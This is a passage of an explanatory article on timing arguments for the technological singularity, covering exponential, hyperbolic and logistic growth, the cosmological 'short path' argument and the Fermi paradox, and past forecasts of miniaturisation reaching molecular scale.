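# Timing arguments for the technological singularity from exponential progress

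## What is meant by a singularity, and which growth curves lead to one?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future period in which technology advances so fast that past experience is no longer a guide to what will happen next. Most writers associate it with machines more intelligent than people. A timing argument is an attempt to infer from the past pace of progress when such a period will come. Its author fits a curve to past growth in some quantity, such as the number of components on a computer chip, the human population or world economic output, and extends the curve into the future to get a date.

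The broadest form of the argument covers the whole history of a technological civilisation. It claims that a species goes from chipping stones to building things molecule by molecule in a tiny fraction of the age of the universe, that the trends of recent decades show this transition is close to its end, and that daily life will change very quickly once the end comes. Each claim could be true without the others. Ten thousand years is very short on a cosmic scale, but a person living during that period can infer almost nothing from this about the next fifty years. Even a correct date for the end of the transition would not establish how quickly people's lives would change afterwards.

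The word goes back to 1958, when the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about how accelerating technology seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) quotes this passage as an early example of the idea.

### Three claims in one word

Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, popularised the term in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Five years later, the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to criticise the concept. According to Hanson's *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, thirteen did, and Vinge replied to them. One of them, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, distinguished at least three claims in the word. Verticality is the claim that progress becomes extremely fast, so that its graph against time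 is almost vertical. Superintelligence is the claim that someone creates minds greater than human ones. Unpredictability is the claim that nobody can know much in advance about what comes after. Bostrom asked whether, if Verticality and Superintelligence came true but Unpredictability did not, people should say that there had been no singularity or that there had been one and Vinge had misdescribed it. He thought the question was purely verbal, but worth settling so that people would stop talking past one another.

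Past growth is evidence about speed, so a timing argument bears most directly on Verticality. It applies to Superintelligence only with the further premise that some amount of computing power, or of something else measurable, is enough for a machine to outthink people. It has no bearing on Unpredictability. Sandberg, who counts nine meanings of "singularity" and credits Bostrom with the main grouping, goes further. He thinks historical data can probably neither support nor refute the versions based on runaway machine intelligence or a limit to prediction, because such data can only reveal a process that is already under way.

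Vinge's version of the singularity fits a timing argument badly. In his reply to the commentators, he called Verticality, the steep part of the growth curve, a plausible side effect of creating superintelligence. The steep part would then come after superintelligence, so data recorded earlier would not show it. An email list discussion in September 1998 led Hanson to conclude that Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast, but that these were not part of his concept of a singularity (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998).

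*Against the singularity hypothesis* uses a definition better suited to questions of timing. A singularity hypothesis specifies a quantity and claims that its growth will accelerate, leading to a discontinuity in human history. The choice of quantity matters because computing hardware, population and economic output have grown along different curves, and the type of curve determines whether it implies a date for the singularity.

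### Exponential, hyperbolic and logistic growth

Exponential growth adds the same percentage every year. If a quantity starts at X₀ and doubles every D years, then after t years it stands at

X(t) = X₀ · 2^(t/D)

and the doubling time D never changes. The stock example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubled about every two years. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, calls it reasonably accurate from 1975 onwards. A doubling every two years makes a factor of 32 in a decade.

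Hyperbolic growth follows the formula

X(t) = C / (T − t)

where C is a constant and T is a date. The quantity doubles each time the wait until T halves. A doubling that begins 20 years before T therefore takes 10 years, the next one takes 5, and the one after that takes two and a half. Infinitely many doublings fit into the 20 years, and at T itself the formula divides by zero.

Logistic growth, the S-curve, has a ceiling K. Sandberg writes it as a rule for the yearly increase, X′ = r(K − X)X, with r a constant. The curve that obeys this rule is

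X(t) = K / (1 + A · e^(−rKt)), with A = (K − X₀)/X₀

While X is much smaller than K, the term K − X hardly changes and growth is almost exponential, with a doubling time of roughly 0.69/(rK). As X grows, each doubling takes longer, and once X passes half of K it cannot double again. The halfway mark is also the inflexion point, where the yearly increase peaks and begins to shrink.

All three curves in the table start at 1 and reach 2 after ten years, which puts the hyperbola's T at year 20. The logistic curve has a ceiling of 100.

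| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.41 | 1.33 | 1.42 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 15 | 2.83 | 4 | 2.82 |
| 19 | 3.73 | 20 | 3.70 |
| 20 | 4 | infinite | 3.96 |
| 50 | 32 | no value | 25.4 |
| 100 | 1,024 | no value | 92.0 |

Over the first ten years the curves are so close that they would be hard to tell apart using rough historical data. At year 20 the exponential and logistic curves still agree to within about one per cent, although the logistic curve will level off at 100 and the exponential will pass 1,000 by the end of the century.

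### Where a date comes from

An exponential has a finite value and slope in every year and grows by the same percentage each year, so the curve alone doesn't single out a date. Getting a date requires a threshold M, a level at which something is supposed to happen. The waiting time is then D · log₂(M/X₀), where D is the doubling time and X₀ is the starting level. With the ten-year doubling of the table, a threshold of 1,000 times the starting level is about 100 years away, and a threshold of a million times is about 200. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that humanity was now in the singularity, and also that the transition was part of one exponential with no single decisive tipping point. Without a threshold, it is hard to know what would count as evidence against the first claim.

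Two thresholds recur in these arguments: machine intelligence above the human level and molecular-scale control. Molecular-scale control is the ability to build objects in quantity by placing chosen atoms or molecules in chosen positions. Atoms have a known size, so miniaturisation trends have a fixed endpoint, but nobody has a comparable figure for intelligence. Bostrom expected molecular-scale control to bring very fast progress, but no singularity unless superintelligence came too, because designing complex machines would still be enormously hard, and Vinge agreed with him.

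In *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, Kendiukhov (2020) distinguishes a "weak" singularity, in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, from a "strong" one, in which it approaches infinity in finite time. He points out that exponential growth alone gives almost no information about when a weak singularity will occur, because the remaining gap between machine and human intelligence may be any size. As an illustration, he uses processor performance as a stand-in for intelligence, doubling every 18 months, and sets the human level at 100 times the machine's. The machine then reaches the human level in about ten years.

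If that factor of 100 is off by a factor of ten, the date moves by only five years. But the estimates of the brain's computing power that Kendiukhov cites range from 3 × 10¹³ to 10²⁵ operations a second. At his doubling time, that range spreads the predicted date over nearly sixty years, and at the low end the fastest computers had already passed the threshold when he wrote.

A hyperbola needs no added threshold, because T is one of the constants in its formula. Fitting the curve to data gives a value for T along with C, as with a famous 1960 equation for world population. Sandberg finds few people, if any, who think it plausible that anything will actually become infinite, which is a reason not to read T as the date of the event. Vinge conceded in 1998 that the greatest weakness of the word "singularity" was its suggestion of something going infinite, which he "certainly did not mean". He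 explained in his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* that a singularity in mathematics is a place where some regularity is lost, and that nothing there need become infinite.

Sandberg compares the infinity at T to the infinities in theories of gravity, which show where the theory stops applying. If the comparison holds, growth must leave the curve by T at the latest. It might then change to a new kind of growth or level off, and the fit can't be used to tell which.

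Growth can also be faster than exponential without becoming infinite at a finite date. But under the general rule X′ = g · X^φ, which Sandberg discusses, any φ greater than 1 gives such a date. The exponent φ measures how strongly a quantity feeds its own growth. Growth is exponential at φ = 1 and follows the hyperbola above at φ = 2. The date is very sensitive to φ. A quantity that starts at 1 and at first grows at 6.9 per cent a year, the rate of a ten-year doubling, reaches infinity after 14 years if φ is 2, after 144 years if φ is 1.1, and after more than 1,400 years if φ is 1.01. No historical record of technology is likely to determine φ that precisely.

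The rule X′ = (1 + log X) · X lies very close to the boundary. It produces a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially but X never becomes infinite. Squaring the logarithm in that rule makes X reach infinity in a finite time.

One paper on economic growth that Sandberg discusses concludes that φ must be exactly 1, since a higher value makes knowledge infinite at a finite date in the future and a lower one makes it start from zero at a finite date in the past. Sandberg objects that a simple model need not hold for all time, and he seems right, since a curve can describe a few centuries well and still give nonsense outside them.

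The logistic curve gives another kind of date, its inflexion point. Some writers use "singularity" to mean the transition around this point, a historically very brief passage from a pre-technological state to one as advanced as it can get. Locating the inflexion point requires knowing the ceiling, and early data carry almost no information about the ceiling. In the table, the inflexion falls around year 65, which can't be inferred from the first twenty years.

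### The choice of scale

Walsh observes that if we measure intelligence on a logarithmic scale, exponential growth in intelligence is linear. In the table, for example, the base-2 logarithm of the exponential column rises by one each decade. Walsh does not try to decide which scale is appropriate.

A curve crosses its threshold in the same year whether the axis shows M or the logarithm of M, and a hyperbola still goes to infinity at T on a logarithmic axis. But how steep a curve looks depends on the scale. The bend in an exponential drawn on linear axes moves when the height of the graph changes. Walsh's point therefore weakens Verticality more than it weakens any particular date. It also weakens arguments that measure one quantity and draw a conclusion about another, such as measuring computing power to reach a conclusion about intelligence.

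In 1998 Vinge sketched how such a step could fail. If the best achievable software improves only with the logarithm of the hardware's speed and memory, Moore's law would produce steady, unexciting gains. He did not claim that this was true, and he called his own formula a bungle because he had no measure of how effective software is. By contrast, Sandberg reports a sketch by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in which steady progress looks like a sudden leap. Machine intelligence climbs in a straight line from a very low level, but people hardly notice until it nears the narrow human range.

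A logarithmic axis is still the best tool for telling the curves apart. An exponential appears as a straight line, a logistic curve bends below that line, and a hyperbola bends above it. Kendiukhov suggests watching for the upward bend as a sign that a finite-time singularity is approaching, but it would be a weak sign because a double exponential also bends upwards.

### Trends and mechanisms

These formulas don't explain why growth should continue. People who argue from past trends reason that a quantity that has grown in this way for a long time will probably keep doing so, without specifying the cause. The weakness of this argument is that whatever has sustained the trend may run out. Others argue from a mechanism that would change the growth rate. This is usually machines that can design better machines, which the statistician I. J. Good called an "intelligence explosion." Yudkowsky's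 division of singularity writers into schools, as the LessWrong Wiki gives it, partly follows this distinction. It places the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who projects measured trends forward, under Accelerating Change, and Good under Intelligence Explosion. Vinge has his own school, the Event Horizon.

Many authors use both kinds of argument. Vinge based his forecast of superhuman intelligence largely on a trend, the steady improvement of computer hardware, and his picture of what would follow on a mechanism. The two kinds of argument can also conflict, because anyone who expects self-improving machines to change the growth rate cannot extend today's curve smoothly past the year those machines arrive.

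Kendiukhov gives an example in which exponential growth becomes hyperbolic. Human engineers improve a machine for ten years, and its performance grows exponentially until it reaches the human level. The machine then takes over the engineering, its growth becomes proportional to the square of its level, and the resulting hyperbola reaches infinity 2.2 years later. The ten years come from a trend and a threshold, while the 2.2 years depend on an assumption about how much a more intelligent engineer speeds up the work. Kendiukhov shows that if the engineer's intelligence helps only logarithmically, performance never reaches infinity. We can't tell from the growth seen so far which version is right, because he can always choose a constant that makes either one match it.

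## Why is the path from stone tools to control over molecules called short?

The path from stone tools to control over molecules is called short because it takes a species little time compared with the age of the universe. This comparison is the basis of the broadest timing argument, which doesn't require a growth curve. People disagree about what follows from the comparison, and much of the dispute is about why nobody has found any sign of other civilisations.

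The contrast between stone tools and control over molecules comes from *Engines of Creation*, a 1986 book on molecular machines by the engineer Eric Drexler. He divides all technology into bulk technology and molecular technology, which would control matter at the molecular scale. The flint workers of 30,000 years ago took stones of trillions of trillions of atoms and knocked off chips of billions of trillions. Potters, bronze-smiths and steelmakers also handled atoms in bulk, and so did the chipmakers of the 1980s, whose transistors each held trillions of atoms. On this view, a stone axe and a microprocessor are both bulk technology, and the greatest breakthrough in history, molecular technology, is still to come.

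Drexler ends the path at molecules because of two laws, which the science website Edge published in *Drexler's Law*. The first is that physical technology evolves towards the limits of physical law, and the second is that a technology near those limits must build with atomic precision. In his book, he adds that an ability that reaches such a limit stops improving permanently. If he is right, the path has an end, so it makes sense to ask how long it is.

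In *SETI*, a short answer to Edge's question about what people had changed their minds on, Kurzweil (2008) estimates that humanity will take about 250 years to cover one stretch of this path, from sending messages on horseback to filling the solar system's matter and energy with intelligence. He thinks most people expect a young technological civilisation to need thousands or even millions of years before its technology spans a solar system. His estimate depends on his law of accelerating returns, the claim that technological progress feeds on itself and so grows at least exponentially.

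In *Answering Fermi's Paradox* (2001), the AI researcher Hugo de Garis says a biological species takes a few centuries to get from inventing radio astronomy to building "artilects", his word for godlike artificial intellects. He regards biological technological intelligence as a fleeting phase compared with the billions of years evolution took to produce the species.

None of them numbers his premises. Put in order, the argument goes roughly like this:

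1. Technology advances towards limits that physical law sets, and near those limits it builds with atomic precision.
2. Humanity has come from chipped stone to within reach of that ability in a few million years at most, and made most of the progress in the last few thousand.
3. Other technological species take about as long.
4. Such species appear at dates scattered over hundreds of millions of years or more.
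5. Therefore, at any given moment, almost every species that ever makes the passage has either not begun it or finished it long ago.

If the path from stone tools to control over molecules takes T years, and species start on it at dates spread evenly over S years, then about T/S of those species are on the path at any one time. If T is 3.3 million years and S is a billion years, that share is about one in 300.

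### The size of the fraction

The oldest known stone tools are about 3.3 million years old, and farming began about 12,000 years ago. The table compares these spans, and those of Drexler and Kurzweil, with the age of the universe, about 13.8 billion years. All the spans run to the present except Kurzweil's, which extends decades into the future.

| Starting point | Years | Share of the universe's age | If that age were one year | Share with 100,000 years added |
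|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stone tools | 3.3 million | 1 in 4,200 | 2 hours 6 minutes | 1 in 4,100 |
| Drexler's flint workers | 30,000 | 1 in 460,000 | 69 seconds | 1 in 106,000 |
| First farming | 12,000 | 1 in 1.15 million | 27 seconds | 1 in 123,000 |
| Kurzweil's horseback messages | 250 | 1 in 55 million | 0.6 seconds | 1 in 138,000 |

### Meeting another civilisation

These fractions matter most for contact with other civilisations. If civilisations reach our present stage at dates spread evenly over a billion years, and our own date falls inside that span, a given civilisation is within 1,000 years of us only if its date falls in a 2,000-year window. The chance of that is two in a million, or one in a million if we come at the very end of the span, where only half the window remains. The other civilisation is therefore almost certainly far behind us or far ahead. One far behind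 us has no radio, so any civilisation we hear from is probably far ahead.

That chance applies to each civilisation separately, so the number we should expect within 1,000 years of us depends on how many civilisations there are. Kurzweil cites two estimates for our galaxy, about 10,000 from the astronomer Frank Drake and about a million from Carl Sagan. The expected number is 0.02 on Drake's estimate and two on Sagan's.

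A billion years may be too narrow a spread. *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI* (Ćirković and Bradbury, 2005) cites an estimate that Earth-like planets began forming more than nine billion years ago and have a median age of 6.4 billion years, well above the Earth's. But most civilisations might die young, in which case the typical one would not be old. *Contact Inequality* (Kipping, Frank and Scharf, 2020) assumes an exponential distribution of lifetimes, in which short-lived civilisations outnumber long-lived ones, and argues that the probability of contact rises in proportion to a civilisation's age. If τ is the mean age, weighting by age turns the density e^(−t/τ)/τ into t · e^(−t/τ)/τ², which has a mean of 2τ. The civilisations we detect would therefore be twice as old, on average, as civilisations in general. First contact would most likely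 be with a civilisation older than ours, as long as the largest mean lifetime we allow is at least e (about 2.7) times our own. This conclusion doesn't require an even spread of ages, but "twice the average age" is a much weaker result than "millions of years ahead".

De Garis used the same sort of division to argue that listening for radio signals is hopeless. If a species is interested in radio for only a few centuries out of billions of years, the odds against hearing from it are tens of millions to one. But he also assumes that the galaxy is full of life, which weakens his argument. If a billion species in the galaxy make the passage at some point, odds of 30 million to one still leave about thirty of them interested in radio now.

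### Why the ratio gives no date

Suppose "short" means less than a thousandth of the age of the universe, or 13.8 million years. The first stone tools were made 3.3 million years ago, so the path from them to control over molecules would still be short if the rest of it took up to 10.5 million years.

The last column of the table shows the same thing with a smaller delay. Another 100,000 years raises the stone-tool figure by three per cent. It changes the others much more, multiplying the farming span by nine and Kurzweil's by 400, but they all stay below one part in 100,000. The premise is therefore very hard to refute, but for the same reason it doesn't help predict whether molecular control will come in 2050 or in 102,050.

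If we estimate a date by treating the present as a random moment in the passage to control over molecules, the answer depends entirely on where we start counting. There would be an even chance that less time remains than has already passed, so the median wait would equal the time elapsed so far. That is 3.3 million years counting from stone tools, 12,000 years from farming, and about 180 years from the electric telegraph. Cosmology gives no basis for choosing among these starting points.

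In describing his method, Drexler separates what is possible from when it will happen. Overcoming Bias' *My Critique Of Drexler* quotes him on "exploratory engineering", which studies "the timeless implications of known physical law" and leaves aside the time-bound consequences of human actions. His example is Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who showed about a century ago that rockets could take people beyond the Earth. Tsiolkovsky could not have predicted from his equations that the first satellite would fly in 1957. The first premise of the cosmological argument is also a claim about what is possible. Estimating when the path to control over molecules will end requires evidence about laboratories and industries, such as the trend in miniaturisation.

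Kurzweil gives a time span of a quarter-millennium, but he derives it from a trend in computing. If that span ends around 2100, the date to which he projects computing power, more than a third of it was still in the future when he wrote. That part is a forecast, so using the span as evidence that the passage is short would be circular.

### One case, not yet complete

Humanity is the only technological species anyone has observed, and it has not finished the path from stone tools to control over molecules. Chemists and biologists make many molecules to order, but nobody yet builds objects in quantity by placing chosen atoms. So we don't know T even for our own species, only that it is more than 3.3 million years if stone tools are the start.

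People who accept the argument usually reply that the Earth is probably typical. For example, the recent conference paper *Self-replicating the Hart-Tipler argument against the existence of extraterrestrial intelligence* argues that other technological species would have developed self-replicating machines because people are already developing them, including 3D-printed robots made from extraterrestrial resources. But one species' attempt to build these machines doesn't show that every technological species succeeds.

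A better reply is that the third premise needs only rough similarity. If other species take ten times as long as we have taken so far, their passage still lasts only 33 million years, or one part in 420 of the age of the universe. A passage a hundred times as long as ours would seriously weaken the argument, because it would last 330 million years, and with starting dates spread over a billion years, about a third of all such species would be partway through it at any moment.

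The archaeological record gives some reason to think a factor of a hundred is plausible. After the first hand axes, stone tools changed little for more than a million years, and nothing in the record suggests that a change was due. A similar species elsewhere might stay at that stage for much longer. Only a species that has come most of the way can measure how long the path took, so our speed is a poor guide to the speed of species that got stuck.

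The starting point is also open to dispute. Chordates, the group that includes all vertebrates, appeared more than half a billion years ago, and half a billion years is one part in 28 of the age of the universe. If we start with the formation of the Earth, the fraction is about a third, which is not short. Tools are the natural place to begin because the argument concerns technology, and De Garis relies on the contrast between slow biology and fast technology. But stone tools, farming and messengers on horseback are all technology, and the first and last rows of the table differ by a factor of 13,000.

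De Garis expects the path to continue past molecules, with artilects going on to femtotechnology, engineering at the scale of atomic nuclei. Centauri Dreams' *SETI at the Particle Level* (2014) reports his later view that whole civilisations may live inside volumes no bigger than a nucleon (a proton or neutron). On this view, Drexler's "permanent" limits apply only to machines made of atoms.

A civilisation may also stall or perish. Restricting the third premise to species that complete the passage allows for this, but the conclusion then no longer covers every civilisation. Stalled civilisations stay on the way for as long as they last, so if one in a hundred stalled and survived indefinitely, they would outnumber those in normal transit, which make up one in 300 on the figures used above. Ćirković and Bradbury observe that humanity had survived for about 60 years since inventing weapons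 of mass destruction, and they treat this as a vague argument against the idea that civilisations always destroy themselves. It is vague mainly because only a species that has not destroyed itself can make such an observation.

### The silence in the sky

Evidence from other civilisations would settle much of this, and the obvious place to look for it is the sky. In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues at Los Alamos, "Where are they?" The conflict between the number of stars and the lack of any visible alien civilisation became known as the Fermi paradox.

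In *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, Hart (1975) argues from the fact that no intelligent beings from space are on Earth now. He calculates that a nuclear-powered ship could travel at a tenth of the speed of light if it set out with about nine times its own weight in fuel. In his scenario, settlers go to the 100 nearest stars, their colonies send out further ships, and the frontier crosses most of the galaxy in 650,000 years, or roughly twice that if the colonists pause between voyages.

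Hart considers it too great a coincidence that other spacefaring species exist but have not had time to reach us. He takes two million years as a generous unit of time, so the galaxy, which is about 10 billion years old, has existed for 5,000 units. The first spacefaring species would have had to take about 5,000 units to appear, and ours would have had to follow less than one unit later. This is the same calculation as the one for contact, with a window of two million years.

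Hart argues that a choice not to visit Earth could explain the absence of extraterrestrials only if the reason for it held for every species at every time. A civilization devoted to contemplation in 600,000 BC may have lost interest in it by 599,000 BC, and its neighbours may never have been interested. Centauri Dreams (2026), a website about interstellar travel, credits the writer David Brin with naming this requirement the principle of non-exclusiveness.

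The physicist Frank Tipler strengthened the argument by replacing settlers with machines. *Extraterrestrial intelligent beings do not exist* (Tipler, 1980) states his conclusion in its title. *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (Tipler, 2007) describes a probe with human-level intelligence that can copy itself. With present rockets it takes 40,000 years to reach the nearest star, where it builds several copies from asteroids and sends them on. Every star system in the galaxy has a probe within 100 million years, or within a few million at a tenth of the speed of light, and the senders have to build only the first one. Centauri Dreams cites a calculation by the astronomer Jason Wright that even probes at Voyager-like speeds could have reached every star within two billion years, well within the galaxy's age.

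Tipler's argument assumes that the path is short. He says most computer experts expect human-level programs within a century or so, and that a species millions of years older than ours must have had them long ago. If the path is short, many older civilisations exist, and those that complete it spread or show themselves, then we should see them. We don't, so at least one of these three premises is false, but we can't tell which from this alone.

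Drexler and Kurzweil both drop the assumption that many civilisations exist. Drexler argues that a civilisation pressing against its limits would use the dust and starlight that go to waste in every galaxy we can see, so there may well be no one there. He adds that a glass of water holds more molecules than there are stars in the visible universe, yet need not contain every possible chemical, and likewise the many stars need not include another civilisation. Kurzweil reasons that exponential growth would make civilisations even slightly older than ours impossible to miss, and concludes that "they don't exist".

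De Garis starts from nearly the same short path but concludes that the galaxy is crowded with artilects that take no more interest in us than we do in rocks. Hart's objection applies fully, because every artilect would have to be indifferent at all times. Indifference would not make them invisible either, so Drexler's wasted starlight would still need explaining. De Garis's later, particle-sized civilisations might avoid that difficulty, but they would require a technology for which nobody has any evidence.

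Other writers have suggested that molecular control makes civilisations quiet. Centauri Dreams (2008) describes the astronomer Milan Ćirković's idea that an advanced culture need not expand much, and notes that molecular nanotechnology might use resources so efficiently that the culture had little reason to look elsewhere. Ćirković and Bradbury give a physical reason why such cultures would be hard to find. The least energy needed to process one bit of information is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T here is the temperature, so computing takes less energy in the cold. Civilisations that care most about computing would move to the cold outer parts of the galaxy, away from where people usually look. This is a better answer to Hart than a shared taste for contemplation, because the physics is the same for every civilisation, but it still requires them all to care more about efficient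 computing than about settling nearby stars.

The silence may also be less informative than Hart and Tipler assume. According to Universe Today, Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983 that the two had overestimated the speed of expansion and had wrongly assumed unlimited growth and colonies that last for millions of years. *The Fermi Paradox revisited* (2022) estimates that, with fewer than a million civilisations in the galaxy, a civilisation must have used radio for more than about 400 years before it is likely to receive a neighbour's transmission. People have used radio for little more than a century, which accounts for the lack of messages but not for the lack of settlers.

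### Rarity, or a step nobody takes

The silence bears directly on the short passage if it means that civilisations fail at the last step. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) argues that it probably doesn't mean this. The Drake equation estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying seven factors, from the rate of star formation to the average lifetime of a civilisation. People usually enter one best guess for each factor, and the paper uses a toy example to show why this misleads. In the example, nine factors each lie between 0 and 0.2. If we use the midpoint, 0.1, for all of them, the chance of a civilisation at each star is one in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have 100 civilisations, and the probability that it has none is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. If we instead draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty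 21 per cent of the time.

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" presents a full model in which the largest uncertainty by far is how often life begins, represented by a distribution with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. The model gives a mean of 27 million civilisations per galaxy but a median of 0.32. Before taking into account that we have found no sign of other civilisations, it gives a 52 per cent probability that we are alone in the galaxy and 38 per cent that we are alone in the observable universe. Taking this into account raises the first probability to between 53 and 99.6 per cent and the second to between 39 and 85 per cent. Failed searches for radio signals add only a few percentage points. The highest values come from the absence of settlement, so they depend on Hart's and Tipler's assumption that some civilisations would have settled the galaxy if they existed.

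In the same calculation, the silence lowers the median estimate of how often life appears by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, depending on the evidence used, but it lowers the median lifetime of civilisations by a factor of about two at most. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the silence is very weak evidence about whether we will soon go extinct or whether interstellar travel is impossible. If they are right, it gives little reason to doubt that a civilisation can complete the passage. But it leaves almost nothing for the third premise to apply to, because there may be no other technological species that we could observe.

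Hanson's *The Great Filter* argues that something must stop nearly all dead matter from becoming a civilisation that spreads across space, and that this obstacle may lie behind us or ahead. The easier it was for life to reach our stage, the worse our chances from here, so Hanson thinks evidence of extraterrestrials would probably be bad news. An obstacle ahead could mean that civilisations perish near the end of the passage, or never develop the means to expand.

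Any such obstacle would have to be extremely reliable. David Kipping's *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) extends the problem from one galaxy to the whole cosmos. He models an "infection", meaning anything that spreads between galaxies and leaves them uninhabitable. At a tenth of the speed of light, infections would have filled half the cosmos by now if just one galaxy in 240,000, or one star in 24 quadrillion, had started one. Kipping told Universe Today that he found it hard to imagine a future obstacle strong enough to keep the number so low. Our existence may be weaker evidence that infections are rare than he suggests, because in his model any observer must live in a galaxy that escaped infection.

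Kipping is also reluctant to put the obstacle in the past, because life appeared so early on Earth that he thinks it must begin easily. Sandberg and colleagues give the early start much less weight. Observers can only exist on a planet where life began early enough for them to evolve, so life's early start on Earth is weak evidence of how often it begins elsewhere. Their conclusion depends on the large uncertainty about the steps behind us. If biologists narrowed it to less than seven orders of magnitude, the silence could become real evidence that civilisations seldom get through the steps ahead.

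## When were trends in miniaturisation expected to reach single molecules?

Two prominent advocates of nanotechnology expected the miniaturisation trends of the 1980s and 1990s to reach single molecules between 2010 and 2020. Researchers can now place a few atoms at a time by mechanical force, but nobody manufactures anything this way, and the finest patterns on commercial chips are still dozens of atoms wide.

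The forecasts were based on an unusually regular trend. *VLSI Device Trends and Limitations* (1988) reports that the smallest features on commercial chips had shrunk by about 13 per cent a year since 1958. *The Future of Solid-State Electronics* (1992), by the IBM physicist Robert Keyes, gives the same rate as a halving every five years. In 1988 Keyes had also plotted how many atoms it took to make a device or store one bit of information, a number that cannot fall below one.

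Counting atoms gives the same date as measuring lengths if all three dimensions of a device shrink together. A cube of side L with atoms spaced a apart contains (L/a)³ atoms. The atom count must halve three times as many times to reach one as L must to reach a, but each halving takes a third as long. Charts of this kind can still give different dates because disk drives and transistors shrank at different rates, and some devices got thinner faster than they got narrower.

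According to a database of old predictions at Elon University, Drexler wrote in *Wired* in 1993 that miniaturisation trends would lead to devices of molecular size "around 2015". He added that a million 1993 supercomputers could then fit in a pocket, but a 2015 phone could match perhaps a few of them.

The best-known version comes from Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist then at Xerox. In MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* (1997), he wrote that someone would have to develop molecular manufacturing by about 2010 or 2020 for computer hardware to stay "on schedule". Merkle thought chipmakers could keep up their pace for only another decade or so with lithography, which uses light to print patterns on a silicon wafer. His extrapolation gives the date by which the industry would need a replacement, but gives no reason to think that anyone would have one by then. He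 called extrapolation "philosophically debatable" and said that no law prevented the schedule from slipping. Chipmakers ended up keeping lithography and moving to light of a much shorter wavelength.

Others made forecasts without this condition. In 2005 the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies published a statement by advocates of preparing for molecular manufacturing. It quotes the AI researcher Doug Lenat, who expected a singularity in less than ten years. The advocates said they weren't experts on the singularity but were experts on nanotechnology, and that general-purpose molecular manufacturing was "likely to be developed within the next ten years". Both developments were due by 2015. The advocates based their forecast on their impression of progress in related technologies, so its failure isn't evidence against any particular curve.

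### Extending the line

The smallest features on the first microprocessor, which Intel sold in 1971, were about 10,000 nanometres across. Neighbouring atoms in a solid are about 0.2 nanometres apart, so features would have to shrink by a factor of 50,000, or 15.6 halvings, to reach atomic spacing. If they halved in size every four years, they would measure about 0.7 nanometres in 2026 and reach atomic spacing in about 2033.

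The date depends heavily on the halving time. The table starts from 10 micrometres in 1971 and uses one nanometre as the size of a small molecule.

| Halving time | Feature size in 2026 | Reaches 1 nm | Reaches 0.2 nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.03 nm | 2011 | 2018 |
| 4 years | 0.7 nm | 2024 | 2033 |
| 5 years | 4.9 nm | 2037 | 2049 |
| 6 years | 17 nm | 2051 | 2065 |

Each extra year in the halving time delays the date of reaching atomic spacing by nearly 16 years. Of the halving times in the table, only three years gives a date within Merkle's range, and that figure was already wrong when he wrote. The five-year halving time that Keyes published gives a date near the middle of this century.

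On chips that manufacturers now sell under names such as "3 nm" and "2 nm", the most closely packed wires have a pitch (the width of a line plus the gap beside it) of about 20 to 35 nanometres, and the transistor gates have a pitch of 45 to 50. Half the smallest wire pitch, 10 to 17 nanometres, is the fairest match for the old feature size. It implies that feature size has halved every five and a half to six years on average since 1971.

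Until about the 1990s, the name of a chip manufacturing process roughly matched a length on the chip, such as the half pitch or the gate length. Chipmakers then kept multiplying the number by about 0.7 for each new generation, because multiplying every length by 0.7 halves the area of a transistor. They continued after they had begun to pack transistors more densely by other means, such as standing parts of them on edge, so nothing on a "2 nm" chip has to be two nanometres wide. Plotting the names, from 10 micrometres in 1971 to 2 nanometres in 2025, gives a halving time of 4.4 years and makes the end of miniaturisation seem very close.

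Short extrapolations were much more accurate than long ones. *VLSI Device Trends and Limitations* expected features of 0.1 micrometres (100 nanometres) around 2000. The industry's 2001 roadmap, which the National Academies reproduce, gives memory chips a half pitch of 130 nanometres in 2001 and 90 in 2004, so the paper's forecast was only a few years early. The roadmap also forecast that in 2016 memory chips would have a half pitch of 22 nanometres, which was about right, and logic chips would have gates 9 nanometres long, about half their actual length.

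Keyes explains that heat can also limit miniaturisation, independently of the size of atoms. When every dimension of a circuit halves and the voltage stays the same, each switching operation takes half as much energy, but four times as many components fit into the same area, so the heat per square centimetre doubles. Designers can lower the voltage only so far, because the barrier in a transistor has to rise and fall by much more than the random thermal energy of the electrons. In 1992, large computers had features of roughly half a micrometre and produced about 30 watts per square centimetre of chip. Engineers had by then shown that they could remove 1,000 watts per square centimetre, but shrinking the features to 0.2 nanometres at constant voltage and speed would raise the heat to 75,000, about twelve times what the surface of the Sun gives off.

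Physics Today published a similar warning in January 2000. If the trend of the time continued, a transistor would switch on the addition or removal of eight electrons by 2010, compared with about 1,000 in 2000. At that rate, the number would fall to one electron in about 2014 and half an electron a year and a half later, so the trend had to break. Keyes, though, noted that engineers had often found ways around proposed limits, and he thought better materials might overcome several of those he discussed.

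Laboratories can be far ahead of industry in miniaturising data storage. In 2012 IBM researchers stored a bit in 12 iron atoms, when disk drives used about a million, according to R&D World's *Determining the Atomic Limits of Magnetic Memory*. Commercial drives would have had to halve the number of atoms per bit every five months to reach one atom by 2020.

### Why small features are not assemblers

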